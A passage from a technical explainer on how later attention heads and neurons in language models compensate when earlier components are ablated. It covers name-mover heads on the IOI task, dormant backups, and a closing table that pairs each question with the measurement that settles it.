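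The count of seven is also uncertain. With different reference values, all ten heads had reliable slopes. When Ahmad and colleagues left the clean run out of the fit, two of the later heads no longer had reliable slopes, and head 8.10 gained one even though it runs before the name movers and so cannot respond to them.

When a unit opposes the answer, much of its opposition may not depend on the ablated component. Across 47 units with a clear contribution in the clean run, the median share of that contribution that depended on the core was only 39%. In one Mistral neuron, the intercept was −1.85 and the slope was −0.21, so removing the core's signal would eliminate only about a tenth of the neuron's opposition. A large negative contribution in the clean run is therefore a poor predictor of how much opposition an ablation will remove.

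### Limits of the sample and the measure

Ahmad and colleagues fixed their list of units before running any doses, so they could not pick units because they happened to respond. But choosing units by their vocabulary favours those that write directly about the verdict, and could miss a component that compensates by redirecting another head's attention. They also measured the verdict as a single token on a single task.

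The measured contributions are total effects, so a unit's contribution could change even if its output stayed the same, as long as a later component had begun to use that output differently. The measurements therefore don't show whether the units or the later components change. Because they are total effects, the contributions of different units also cannot be added up to give the gap.

Head 11.10, the second negative name mover, shows how much the other components can matter. Its response to the altered name movers was curved, and a linear fit explained only 41% of the variation. Much of what it reads from the name movers passes through head 10.7. When Ahmad and colleagues altered 10.7 along with the name movers, the linear fit explained 97%, and the slope nearly quadrupled. They treat this as an exception that the law explains once the missing head is included. That is reasonable, but in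 an ordinary ablation 10.7 is free to respond, and the response of 11.10 is curved.

Ahmad and colleagues found some independent support by using only the weights to compare what the core writes with what each later unit reads. Units that were better aligned with the core tended to have steeper slopes, with rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82 in the four models. This suggests that the responses follow the model's wiring and are not produced by the intervention itself. However, alignment predicted the units' clean effects about as well, so the relationship is not specific to the slope. On the IOI task, alignment with a head's queries predicted the slope, but alignment with its keys or values did not. This result covers only ten heads, but it agrees with the evidence that later heads compensate by changing where they attend.

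### Can a dormant backup follow a line?

A backup that is inactive in the clean run can still produce a straight line. The gradual backup in the table above contributes nothing while the early component is at full strength, then contributes steadily more as that component weakens. Its line on the dose scale crosses zero at a dose of 1. Several of the Llama units behave much like this, with almost no clean effect and a reliable negative slope, although their contributions are only thousandths of a logit.

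The line does count against an abrupt switch, at least in the averages and within the range tested. Even there, a unit that switched on only after a larger disturbance would look flat and be left out of the count. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't rule out a component that is uncoupled in the clean model and activates only under ablation.

Rushing and Nanda offer a reason to expect inactive backups. Under what they call the iterative inference hypothesis, each layer refines the current guess at the next token, and several heads may be able to do the same job. The earliest capable head does it and writes a signal that the job is done. If that head is ablated, the signal is missing and a later head does the job instead. As evidence, they report that the backup name movers do copy names in some ordinary text. The backups also began copying names on the IOI task when they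 received the residual stream that the name movers normally read. That intervention is equivalent to deleting every layer in between, so it shows that the backups can copy names on this task, but not that a "job done" signal normally stops them. The hypothesis also does not easily explain why previous-token and induction heads do not seem to be repaired.

### Which measurement settles which question

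The gap between the direct and total effects shows only that something after the ablated component changed and offset a known number of logits. That change may be only in the normalisation scale. Learning more about the mechanism requires another measurement.

| Question | Measurement | How to read it |
|---|---|---|
| Was the later component opposing the answer? | Its direct contribution in the clean and ablated runs, at the clean scale | A negative value that moves towards zero is released opposition. A value near zero that rises is new support. |
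| Does it respond to the ablated component, or do both depend on something earlier? | Change only the input it receives from the ablated component | Its output changes only if it responds to that component. |
| Is it a dormant backup or irrelevant? | Ablate it in the intact model and again with the primary components removed | A dormant backup matters only in the second run. An irrelevant component matters in neither. |
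| Does it respond gradually or switch on? | Weaken the early component in steps and examine each prompt separately | A switch gives a jump on each prompt, even if the average is smooth. |
| Does the component write something different, or do later ones use its output differently? | Its direct contribution at each step, alongside its total effect | If only the total effect changes, the change lies further downstream. |
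| Does its response reduce the damage? | Freeze it at its clean output after the ablation | If the score falls further, the response was helping. |
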